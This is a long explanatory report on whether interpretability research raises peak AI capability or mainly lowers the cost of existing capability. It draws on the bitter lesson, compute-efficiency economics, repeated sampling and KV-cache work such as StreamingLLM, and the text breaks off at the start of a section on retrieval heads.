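# Does interpretability research raise peak AI capability or make existing capability cheaper?

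## Background: interpretability, the spillover worry and the bitter lesson

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model's internal computations produce its answers. Researchers examine the numbers stored in the model and the numbers it computes as it runs. Much of this work aims to improve safety. Ordinary testing shows only how a model behaves on the inputs someone thought to try, and examining its internals might reveal deception or a dangerous skill that the tests missed.

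Some researchers worry that knowledge of how models work might also help people build stronger ones or run existing ones for less money. This would be capability spillover, an unintended gain in what AI can do, or in how cheaply it does it, from research with another purpose. People often respond to this worry by citing Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that AI has advanced mainly through general methods and growing computing power, and that these have outperformed built-in human insight in the long run.

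### Inside a language model

The models in this debate are mostly language models. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write a sentence, it outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In each calculation, the model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them with arithmetic and passes the results to the next. The numbers the layers use to transform the lists are the model's weights (or parameters), which are the same for every text. The lists themselves are called activations, and they change with the text.

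Training is the process that sets a model's weights, which start out random. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. At the end, the developer freezes the weights. Running the finished model is called inference. Training is very expensive, but the developer pays for it once per model. Inference costs a little each time somebody asks a question, which adds up to a lot for a popular model.

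Developers design the training but don't specify how the model should do any particular task, and in almost all cases they don't understand the mechanisms it learns, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out. These mechanisms can be odd. One of the paper's examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the kind of sum in which nine o'clock plus five hours makes two o'clock. The network used a method built on the Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

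Most current language models are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads that carry information from one place in the text to another. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024), following earlier work by Elhage and colleagues, describes two calculations that each head does. The first determines where to draw information from. The head uses a matrix of weights to combine the activations at the current token with those at each earlier token into a score, which sets how much that earlier token counts. The second calculation uses a different matrix to determine what the head passes on from the tokens that count. The paper studies InternLM2-1.8B, a small model by current standards, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each, or 384 heads in total.

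### A head that copies an earlier pattern

A language model can correctly predict that "Okafor" comes next in the text "Captain Okafor opened the hatch. Nobody thanked Captain", even if the name never occurred in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes induction heads, the attention heads behind this behaviour. When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next.

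This takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the activations at "Okafor" now include the fact that "Captain" came just before. The head in the later layer then compares the current token, the second "Captain", with this copied information at all the earlier positions. The match is at "Okafor", so that position gets most of the weight and "Okafor" becomes the likely next word. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough, because "Okafor" and the second "Captain" have no information in common at the start. The same paper stresses that induction heads are ordinary heads that learn to do this during standard training.

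An explanation like this could be plausible but wrong, so researchers test it by interfering with the model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models had to pick up patterns in artificial sequences of tokens while the output of every induction head was replaced with zeros. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights dropped to chance. A model with 3 billion weights stayed above chance but got much worse. Losing any 20 or 50 heads might have hurt the models just as much, so the researchers also zeroed the same number of other heads, picked at random. This made little or no difference.

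Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as finding a model's parts, guessing what each one does, and checking the guess. Induction heads are about as clean an example as the field has. Most parts of a model are messier. Single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so it isn't clear what the right "parts" are. The two-head account comes from toy models with two layers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, although the core principle still holds.

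### The spillover worry

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. They name "improved network design" as one such goal, and they expect the same knowledge to help with faster inference and better training. The field's own account of success therefore includes the possibility of spillover.

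The simplest form of the worry, as Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) put it in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, is that understanding a system better makes it easier to improve. Better biology led to better medicine, and they see no reason for machine learning to be different. Once the research is published, engineers who want a more capable product can use it as easily as those who want a safer one.

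A commenter on the forum post *Interpretability externalities case study* argued that a finding that could serve either safety or capability will mostly end up serving capability, because improving models is easier than making them safe and many more people work on it. Another participant disagreed, though neither had data. They argued that if there are already many easy ways to improve a model, one more may hardly matter, whereas a single workable method could help a lot with a problem where nobody has one.

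Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most advances in AI up to 2023 had come from high-level insight plus trial and error, and that close study of particular networks had contributed very little. This reassured them only somewhat, because interpretability might have been too weak to help anybody yet, including safety researchers, and its usefulness for safety and for capabilities would probably grow together. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, held the most extreme version of this view. He guessed that proper alignment (making a model reliably pursue what its developers intend) requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary code, that performs about as well as OpenAI's early model GPT-2. He expected understanding that deep to bring a high risk of massive capability gains.

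Researchers disagree about how to respond to the spillover worry, as much because of temperament as evidence. Nate Soares, who supports interpretability research, argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that researchers should keep closed any work that could significantly advance the capability frontier, though he guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told Hobbhahn and Chan that he took direct effects on capability seriously but found indirect effects too hard to trace, and that worrying about the indirect ones mostly paralyses people. He wanted a large field that publishes its work.

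### Sutton's essay

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. His short, mostly historical essay opens with the claim that general methods that make use of computation are in the end the most effective, by a large margin, because the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. Sutton thinks researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to get better results. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest.

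Sutton's first case is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. Most computer chess researchers had worked on methods that drew on human understanding of the game, and by Sutton's account they took the defeat badly. Go followed the same course some twenty years later. Researchers first put enormous work into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and that work proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search effectively at scale. Self-play also mattered, because a program that learns by playing against itself can turn computing power into skill without a human teacher.

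The other two cases are about perception. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them, and deep learning later used even more computation and less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, early researchers wrote programs that searched for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern neural networks have only convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and certain kinds of invariance built in, and they perform much better.

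Sutton sees the same pattern in all four cases. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and is satisfying to do. Later, progress plateaus and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning. The lesson is bitter because the winning method is not the one people were fond of. Sutton also writes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so designers should build in only the methods that can discover that complexity, not what humans have already discovered.

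Sutton opposes only one use of insight, which is giving a system ready-made conclusions about chess, speech or space. He says that building in human knowledge always helps for a while, and that knowledge and computation need not conflict, though in practice they tend to. He also does not claim that computing power is enough without ideas, since people had to think of search, self-play and convolution.

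Sutton also does not discuss research that examines a system after training. He comes closest when he tells the field to stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, but there he is discussing what designers should build into a system. He ranks methods by the performance they eventually reach. He cites falling costs as the cause of the pattern he describes, but makes no claim about the cost of delivering existing performance or how many people can afford it.

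Sutton has since softened the claim. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), he called the lesson an empirical observation about one seventy-year period and said it need not hold for the next seventy years. He is also unsure whether language models are an example of it, because they use massive computation but also learn a vast amount of human knowledge from their training text. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he said we would have to see whether an opposing approach supersedes language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

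### A higher peak or a lower price

The bitter lesson reply is that interpretability will follow this history and add little to capability, because findings about a model's insides are human insight, and general methods and more computing power will overtake whatever engineers build on them. Lawrence Chan gave a short version in the discussion under *Interpretability externalities case study*, writing that the lesson applies to almost all attempts to build additional structure into neural networks.

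"Capability" can mean two things here. Suppose the best model in existence solves 60 out of 100 hard problems, at a cost of ten dollars a problem. A finding that lets its developer build a model that solves 70 has raised peak capability, the best performance any existing model reaches at whatever cost. Call it a frontier-advancing finding. A different finding might leave the score at 60 and bring the cost down to one dollar, or let a second company reproduce the model for a fraction of the original outlay. That is a cost-reducing finding. Nothing new has become possible, but more people can now pay for it. (A developer can also spend the saving on a stronger model, so the two are not sealed off from each other.)

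People who worry about spillover have meant both higher peak capability and cheaper existing capability. Soares wrote about the capability frontier. A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post worried, among other things, that interpretability would help somebody quantize a network better (store its numbers with fewer bits) and so run it faster. Which of these effects have interpretability findings produced? If the bitter lesson reply is a good answer to one worry, does it also answer the other?

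## How one saving can lower the price and raise the peak

Suppose a developer learns how to train its current model for a quarter of the money. It can keep the savings, or it can spend its full budget on a model that would previously have cost four times as much. The effect of the same finding on capability therefore depends partly on who has it and how they use it.

A single finding can both reduce costs and advance the frontier. Peak capability is defined without regard to cost, but nobody has unlimited money, so in practice the peak is whatever the largest real budget can buy. Anything that lets that budget buy more can raise the peak.

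### One curve, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown give a simple economic model of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A developer invests i dollars in computing. Hardware turns the dollars into b arithmetic operations, so b = h(i). The training method turns those operations into performance p, so p = a(b). Performance is therefore p = a(h(i)), or f(i) for short. Cheaper chips improve h, and better training methods improve a. An interpretability finding that helped engineers train a model more efficiently would improve a.

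On a graph, f is a curve with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. An efficiency gain shifts the whole curve. The shift can be read as a move to the left, because a given level of performance now needs less money. More people can then afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same shift can be read as a move up, because a given amount of money now buys more performance, which is the performance effect.

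In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, illustrates the same idea with round numbers. Suppose a $10 million model solves 40% of some important set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. A finding that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and of the 60% model to $50 million. On the same curve, a developer who still spends $100 million would now reach about 66%.

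### Two budgets and a fourfold gain

We can compare two developers using a formula with the same shape. Let performance be p = 10 log₁₀(E × C), where C is the budget in millions of dollars and E is efficiency, which starts at 1. Every tenfold increase in spending adds ten points. A small company with $10 million scores 10, and a large one with $1 billion scores 30.

Now suppose a published finding makes training four times as efficient, so E becomes 4. The small company's score rises to 10 log₁₀(40), or about 16, and the large company's rises to 10 log₁₀(4,000), or about 36. Both gain about six points, because multiplying by four inside the logarithm adds the same amount to the score at every budget, so the gap between them remains 20 points.

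Suppose that a useful skill appears in models that score 15 or more. Before the finding, a model with this skill cost about $32 million, which was more than the small company had. It now costs about $8 million, which the small company can afford. Suppose also that a second skill, which no model has yet, appears at a score of 35. A model with that skill would have cost more than $3 billion and now costs about $790 million, so the large company can build one. The same finding has therefore made an existing capability available to more developers and led to a new one. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern with three kinds of developer, and apply it to dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones.

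A fourfold gain isn't unusual. Amodei guessed that efficiency gains of all kinds came to about that much each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* separates "catch-up" progress from progress at the frontier, a distinction similar to the one between the access effect and the performance effect. Its author expects catch-up efficiency to grow about twentyfold in a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

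The gap is constant because the example measures performance as a logarithm of compute, and other measures can give different results. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argued that diminishing returns to compute would let "meek" models, trained on small budgets, approach the performance of the best. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, showed that this depends on the measure. It considers a leader whose spending grows exponentially and a follower whose spending stays flat, while both benefit from the same improvements in chips and methods. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. A logarithm grows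 faster than that, so the leader stays ahead. In the example above, the gap would widen by ten points each time the large company multiplied its spending by ten while the small one's spending stayed the same.

The same two models can converge on one measure but not on another. If the follower answers 90% of questions correctly and the leader 99%, and each then cuts its errors by a factor of ten, they will score 99% and 99.9%. The gap between their scores falls from 9 points to 0.9, but the follower still makes ten times as many mistakes. For Fogelson and colleagues, which measure matters would depend on what the user needs. An engineer who checks an AI agent's code every few hours will eventually find the two models about equally good, while one who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible will keep paying for the better model.

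### More attempts for the same money

Pilz and colleagues focus on the cost of training, but a saving on inference works in a similar way when a model can try a problem more than once. If each attempt costs c, a budget of B for one problem buys n = B/c attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

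With a budget of $10 and a cost of 50 cents per attempt, a model can make 20 attempts at a hard problem with q = 0.05, and it solves the problem 64% of the time. Halving the cost per attempt allows 40 attempts and raises the success rate to 87%, even though the chance of success on each attempt is still 5%. Alternatively, the user can keep the 64% success rate and pay $5.

The effect is proportionally largest at the edge of what a model can do. If q is one in ten thousand, at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds about 9.5% of the time, and at least one of two thousand about 18%, so halving the price of an attempt nearly doubles the success rate on the same budget. Someone with a very large budget and a problem that no model has solved is in roughly this position, so cheaper attempts can lead to a first solution.

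This arithmetic makes two assumptions that often fail. The first is that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, q. Real problems differ in difficulty, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that putting an average success rate into the formula overestimates how many problems get solved. Suppose the model has a 10% chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the others. The average is still 5%, but 20 attempts now solve 44% of the problems instead of 64%. Forty attempts solve 49%, and more attempts can never solve over 50%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) accounts for this by applying the formula to each problem separately and averaging the results.

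The other assumption is that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. A formal proof checker comes close to guaranteeing this, but a set of software tests can pass a faulty program. According to the review of earlier work in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), such false positives limit what resampling can achieve, and the best number of attempts is often small. In the geometry experiments of *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 attempts to 16 on a hard set of problems raised coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, from 60.3% to 68.9%. The share for which the system picked a right answer rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%, because the learned verifier couldn't recognise the additional right answers.

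So cheaper inference raises achievable performance most clearly in mathematics, programming and other work where answers can be checked reliably. In other work, much of the saving lowers the price of existing capability without raising the peak.

### Cheaper attempts also train better models

Repeated attempts matter during training too. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) calls repeated sampling the backbone of reinforcement learning from verified rewards, in which the model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in detail. Each attempt is called a rollout. Each adjustment changes the model, so it has to generate new rollouts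 for the next round, and the developer pays for inference each time.

One widely used method, group relative policy optimization, has the model make several attempts at the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem, even though the developer has paid for all the attempts. When each attempt has a q = 0.05 chance of success, a group of 8 contains at least one success only 34% of the time, and a group of 16 does so 56% of the time. Halving the cost of an attempt therefore lets the developer double the group size for the same money, so the model can learn from many more hard problems.

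How much a developer saves overall depends on the share of training time spent generating rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, with long outputs, over 90% of each training step. The share was lower in their own tests, at 49% to 58%, partly because the answers were shorter. If the share is 70%, halving the time for rollouts would shorten each step by 35%, so the same budget would cover about one and a half times as many steps.

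Engineers already carry savings on inference over into training:

- *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports on a model at the scale of a hundred billion weights. Quantizing it to 8 bits for the rollouts cut the time they took by 30% and the total training time by nearly 20%.
- In *FP8-RL* (2026), 8-bit rollouts were 10–20% faster for ordinary models and 30–50% faster for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. Quantizing the KV cache as well (the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which attention reads at each step) brought the combined speedup to as much as 44%.
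- *Beat the long tail* (2025) used speculative decoding, in which a cheap procedure guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. It cut generation time by up to 50% without hurting the accuracy of the trained model.

These techniques show that cheaper inference can make training cheaper. None of them came out of interpretability, but an interpretability finding that cut the cost of inference could have the same effect.

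Rollouts run on the same software that serves customers, but a method that speeds up the average answer may save less than expected in training, because a training step often has to wait for its slowest rollout. The probabilities that the model assigns to tokens during generation must also match those that the training software computes, and low precision can make them differ. Mak, Golestan and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models*, ran the whole process with 4-bit numbers. Their correction reduced the accuracy loss relative to 16-bit training from 4.9% to 1.1%. FP8-RL also needed a statistical correction to keep accuracy comparable.

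More reinforcement learning may raise the peak, or it may only make the model more reliable at things it could already do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes cases where training raises the success rate of a single attempt but reduces the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that scaling up reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that their predecessors could not do with any number of attempts, largely because they learned to make good use of longer outputs. Both can be true of different training runs. Cheaper rollouts let a developer train more, and how far that raises the peak depends on the problems, the checker and the algorithm.

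### When the two effects come apart

In the example with two budgets, everyone gained equally. Some circumstances produce mostly one effect.

When performance is close to a ceiling, savings mostly have an access effect. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. The leader has almost nothing left to gain, so each new saving mainly helps others catch up. The ceiling can also be practical. A voice control system that needs to recognise twenty commands doesn't get more useful when it learns to recognise rare words.

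If the large company in the example instead keeps its fourfold gain secret, it goes from 30 to 36 while the small company stays at 10, so the peak rises but nobody else can do anything new. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone can read published interpretability research, but a company can build on it and keep the result secret.

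Compression of a finished model is the clearest case of a finding that lowers cost. Quantization tries to preserve the original model as closely as possible, so apart from luck, a single attempt by the compressed model will be no better than one by the original. *Jet-RL* (2026) reports that 8-bit numbers are, at best, up to twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, with no loss on the tasks tested. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, is similar when a small model copies a large one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, judges that distillation largely produces an access effect.

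Even so, a compressed model can get more out of a fixed budget. In the problem with q = 0.05 and 20 attempts for $10, suppose compression halves the cost but lowers q to 0.04. The budget then buys 40 attempts, which raises the chance of at least one success from 64% to 80%. Compression helps here as long as q stays above about 2.5%. The developer can also use the compressed model to generate rollouts for training the full one. The limit applies to a single attempt by the compressed model, and the developer can get past it through repeated attempts or by training the full model.

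### Gains that depend on scale

A finding can also lower the price and raise the peak by different amounts if it helps more at one scale than at another. Suppose the new training method from the example quadruples efficiency at $1 billion but does nothing at $10 million. The large company goes to 36, and the small one stays at 10 whether or not the method is published.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to sort past innovations on this basis. They compare a new method with the one it replaced, at a low and a higher level of computing power. They call an innovation compute-independent if its benefit is similar at both levels, and compute-dependent if the benefit is small or negative at the low level and large at the higher one. They express the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the computation the old method needs to reach a given performance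 divided by the computation the new method needs to match it. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much computation, and a gain below 1 means it needs more.

They took one set of estimates from earlier publications. They also trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, for 50,000 steps each, and counted how many steps each variant needed to match the unmodified model.

| Innovation | Class | Gain estimated from earlier work | Gain at about 50 million weights | Gain at about 110 million weights |
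|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7–11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention (heads read only some earlier tokens) | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (heads share keys and values) | dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
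| Layer normalization (keeps activations in a steady range) | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | independent | not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The estimates from earlier work support the main conclusion that the biggest gains have come from innovations that need scale. The experiments are much weaker evidence. Neither of the compute-dependent methods beat the unmodified model even at the larger size, so the experiments did not show the expected benefit. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half as the model roughly doubled in size, so their benefit was not similar at both sizes. The results are also odd because both compute-dependent methods finished with a lower error than the unmodified model at the larger size, which by the paper's own formula should have given them a gain of at least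 1.

The classification of multi-query attention depends on whether one counts savings in training or in inference. It doesn't make training more efficient, but it shrinks the KV cache by sharing keys and values, and in the original experiments it made one part of inference about twelve times faster. This saving matters more as models get larger and texts get longer, which is largely why Sanderson and colleagues call the technique compute-dependent. In this report's terms, it is a cost-reducing innovation whose savings go mainly to people who run big models.

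A larger set of experiments gave similar results for the big innovations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Most of the smaller improvements to transformers since 2017 did not show gains that depended on scale in this way. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, the researchers attribute 88% of the total gain (measured in logarithms) to two changes that depend on scale, the transformer itself and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. They conclude that larger developers gain more from better algorithms. The extrapolation is long, since the largest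 model they trained had 29 million weights.

A finding may be most useful at a different scale from the one at which it can be discovered. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued innovations and estimated how much computation their developers had used. By its estimate, half of them would have been possible even if developers had been limited to the computation that trained GPT-2, or to eight modern AI chips. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), who worked on the Sanderson study, reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that people can extrapolate from small experiments to large models. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of chips. For interpretability, which often studies small models, this means that a finding from a modest academic lab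 could still mostly benefit the largest developers, or could do nothing at their scale.

### Do developers spend what they save?

A saving raises the peak only if somebody with a large budget reinvests it. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong models that had been cheap to train, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. Epoch AI argued instead that more efficient algorithms would probably increase total spending on computing.

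People often support this with the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently sometimes increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI doesn't put much weight on the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces overall consumption, and no general law requires AI to follow either pattern. The outcome depends on how readily people replace other things with AI when it gets cheaper. They will spend a larger share of their money on AI if they can hand a lot of human work to it, but they will spend less if they only want so much of it.

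Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect better methods to increase spending. They raise the performance that a very large training run would reach, which makes the run a more attractive investment, and they make AI affordable for tasks where it used to be too expensive. The record so far is consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given level of language model performance after the first stage of training has fallen about threefold a year, while spending on AI computing has grown more than a thousandfold over the deep learning era. Amodei, who works in the industry, also says that companies put the gains entirely into training smarter models.

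Efficiency improved enormously while spending soared, so efficiency doesn't always cut spending. This doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. Investors might have invested heavily in AI anyway, and Amodei was arguing for a policy in which his company has a stake. Epoch AI also cites a precedent against its own case. Spending on computers in the United States grew to about 1% of the economy by 2000 while computing got steadily cheaper, but that share then declined, perhaps because most people had the computers they wanted. The same could happen to AI if it stopped getting more useful. Epoch AI expects otherwise because it thinks AI may eventually do a large part of human work.

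More recent figures show no sign of saturation among developers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, updated in November 2026, shows Anthropic's spending on computing growing fourfold a year. The evidence on customers is more mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI spending was rising as the price per token fell, and that Uber had used up its entire AI budget in the first four months of the year. Uber has since capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. Under a fixed cap, cheaper tokens give each employee more attempts for the same $1,500, as in the formula for n, rather than lowering the bill.

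### Three questions about a finding

A finding raises peak capability if it improves the best result at the largest budget anyone will spend. A gain on a small model is weak evidence of that. Better evidence would be a test on a leading model, or at least a gain that holds across several model sizes. If the finding only makes attempts cheaper, whether it raises the peak also depends on having a reliable checker or a training process that can use the extra attempts.

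Whether interpretability research lowers the cost of a fixed result is usually easier to measure than whether it raises peak capability, since one can hold the score constant and compare the bills. A model that is twice as fast but somewhat worse has not delivered the same result for half the price.

Who can use a saving depends on whether the finding is published, the scale at which it works, and the access it requires. Many methods need the model's weights, which the customers of a closed service don't have. A published method that halves the cost of inference without any loss of quality would lower the price of existing performance for everyone who runs their own models. The largest developers could also spend the saving on reinforcement learning, which might raise the peak.

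## Findings that make a model cheaper to run

Some interpretability researchers now set out to make models cheaper. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 200 papers that use knowledge of a model's internals to change it, and sorts the uses into three goals: alignment, capability and efficiency. Efficiency covers both training and inference. Capability here means making a given model better at, say, reasoning or a particular language, which isn't the same as raising peak capability.

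In two especially well-documented lines of work on inference, observations about attention heads led to a smaller KV cache.

### What the cache costs

An attention head uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. It compares the current token with the key to decide how much of the value to pass on. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

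The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number.

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. The head dimension is the length of each list. In older models, every attention head has its own keys and values. Many newer ones use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so there are fewer key-value heads than attention heads.

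Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and a head dimension of 128. Each head stores a key and a value for every token, so each token needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers, or 131,072 bytes at 2 bytes each. A text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore needs 16.8 GB, about as much memory as the model's weights, which take about 16 GB at the same precision.

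All the conversations on a chip can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache. A chip with 80 GB of memory has 64 GB left after loading this model (slightly less in practice, because the software needs some working memory), which is enough for three such conversations.

The cache also takes time to read. *PRISM* (Park and Park, 2026) works through the same case and points out that the chip has to read the whole cache for every token it generates but does little arithmetic with it. The chip's processors therefore spend much of the time waiting for memory. A smaller cache lets one chip serve more people and answer each one faster.

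### Attention sinks and StreamingLLM

Limiting the cache to the most recent tokens breaks the model, but also keeping the first few tokens prevents this. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, ran Llama-2-13B on the text of a book and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

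To find out why the first four tokens of a book matter so much thousands of tokens later, Xiao, Tian and colleagues plotted the attention patterns of the heads in Llama-2-7B. Beyond the first two layers, a large share of the attention went to the first token, whatever it was. In texts of 4,096 tokens, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first token. They named such tokens attention sinks.

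Their explanation comes from softmax, the formula that turns a head's scores into attention weights. If token i has score xᵢ, its weight is e^xᵢ divided by the sum of e^xⱼ over all the tokens in the cache. These weights add up to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first tokens are a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to them.

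This also explains the collapse. Suppose the first token contributes 9 to the sum and all the others together contribute 1. A token that contributes 0.5 then gets 5% of the attention. If the software deletes the first token, the sum falls to 1 and the same token gets 50%. Every remaining token now counts ten times as much as before, and nothing like this happened in training.

To test whether the meaning of the opening words mattered, the researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity stayed low at 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their content. The researchers also trained small models from scratch with a placeholder token at the start of every training text. For these models, keeping the placeholder alone was enough, whereas an ordinary model of the same size needed several of its first tokens.

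The resulting method, StreamingLLM, keeps four initial tokens plus a window of recent ones, and numbers positions by their place in the cache rather than in the original text. It needs no retraining. Models ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens, and generated each token up to 22.2 times faster than the only alternative of acceptable quality, which recomputes the keys and values of the whole window for every new token. Memory use was about the same. Since the slow alternative reached nearly the same perplexity, this is a clear example of a cost-reducing finding. (The 22.2 is flattering, though, because few people would have paid for the slow alternative.)

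StreamingLLM uses much less memory than keeping the full cache, but the model can no longer look up anything that has dropped out of the window. With 2,048 tokens, the cache in the worked example shrinks from 16.8 GB to 0.27 GB. In one test with a cache of that size, a model answered 75% of questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back, and none when it was 2,300 tokens back. On questions about long stories, StreamingLLM scored 11.6, against 18.7 for cutting out the middle of the text. It suits a chat that depends on the last few exchanges, but not questions about a long contract.

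Interpretability, in the broad sense of examining a trained model's activations, clearly helped here, but the analysis was simple. It consisted of a plot of average attention and an experiment with line breaks, and an engineer who happened to try keeping the first few tokens could have found the fix without either. Other people came close using different methods. Xiao, Tian and colleagues cite a proposal by Evan Miller, also from 2023, to change softmax so that a head can attend to nothing, and a theoretical study of long texts that led to a similar pattern of attention.

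StreamingLLM did not depend on knowing how a model produces a sink. Its paper lists NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers among the software that adopted it, and it had long been in use when *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries (the lists that heads match against keys), the first layer's processing of position, and structure in the keys. Models that lack any one of these parts still develop sinks, so other architectures probably produce them in other ways.

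### Retrieval heads and DuoAttention

StreamingLLM gives every head the same short memory, which is wasteful if only some heads use distant text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found evidence that only some do in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They took the idea partly from induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and reasoned that other heads might specialise in finding a requested fact and copying it into the answer.

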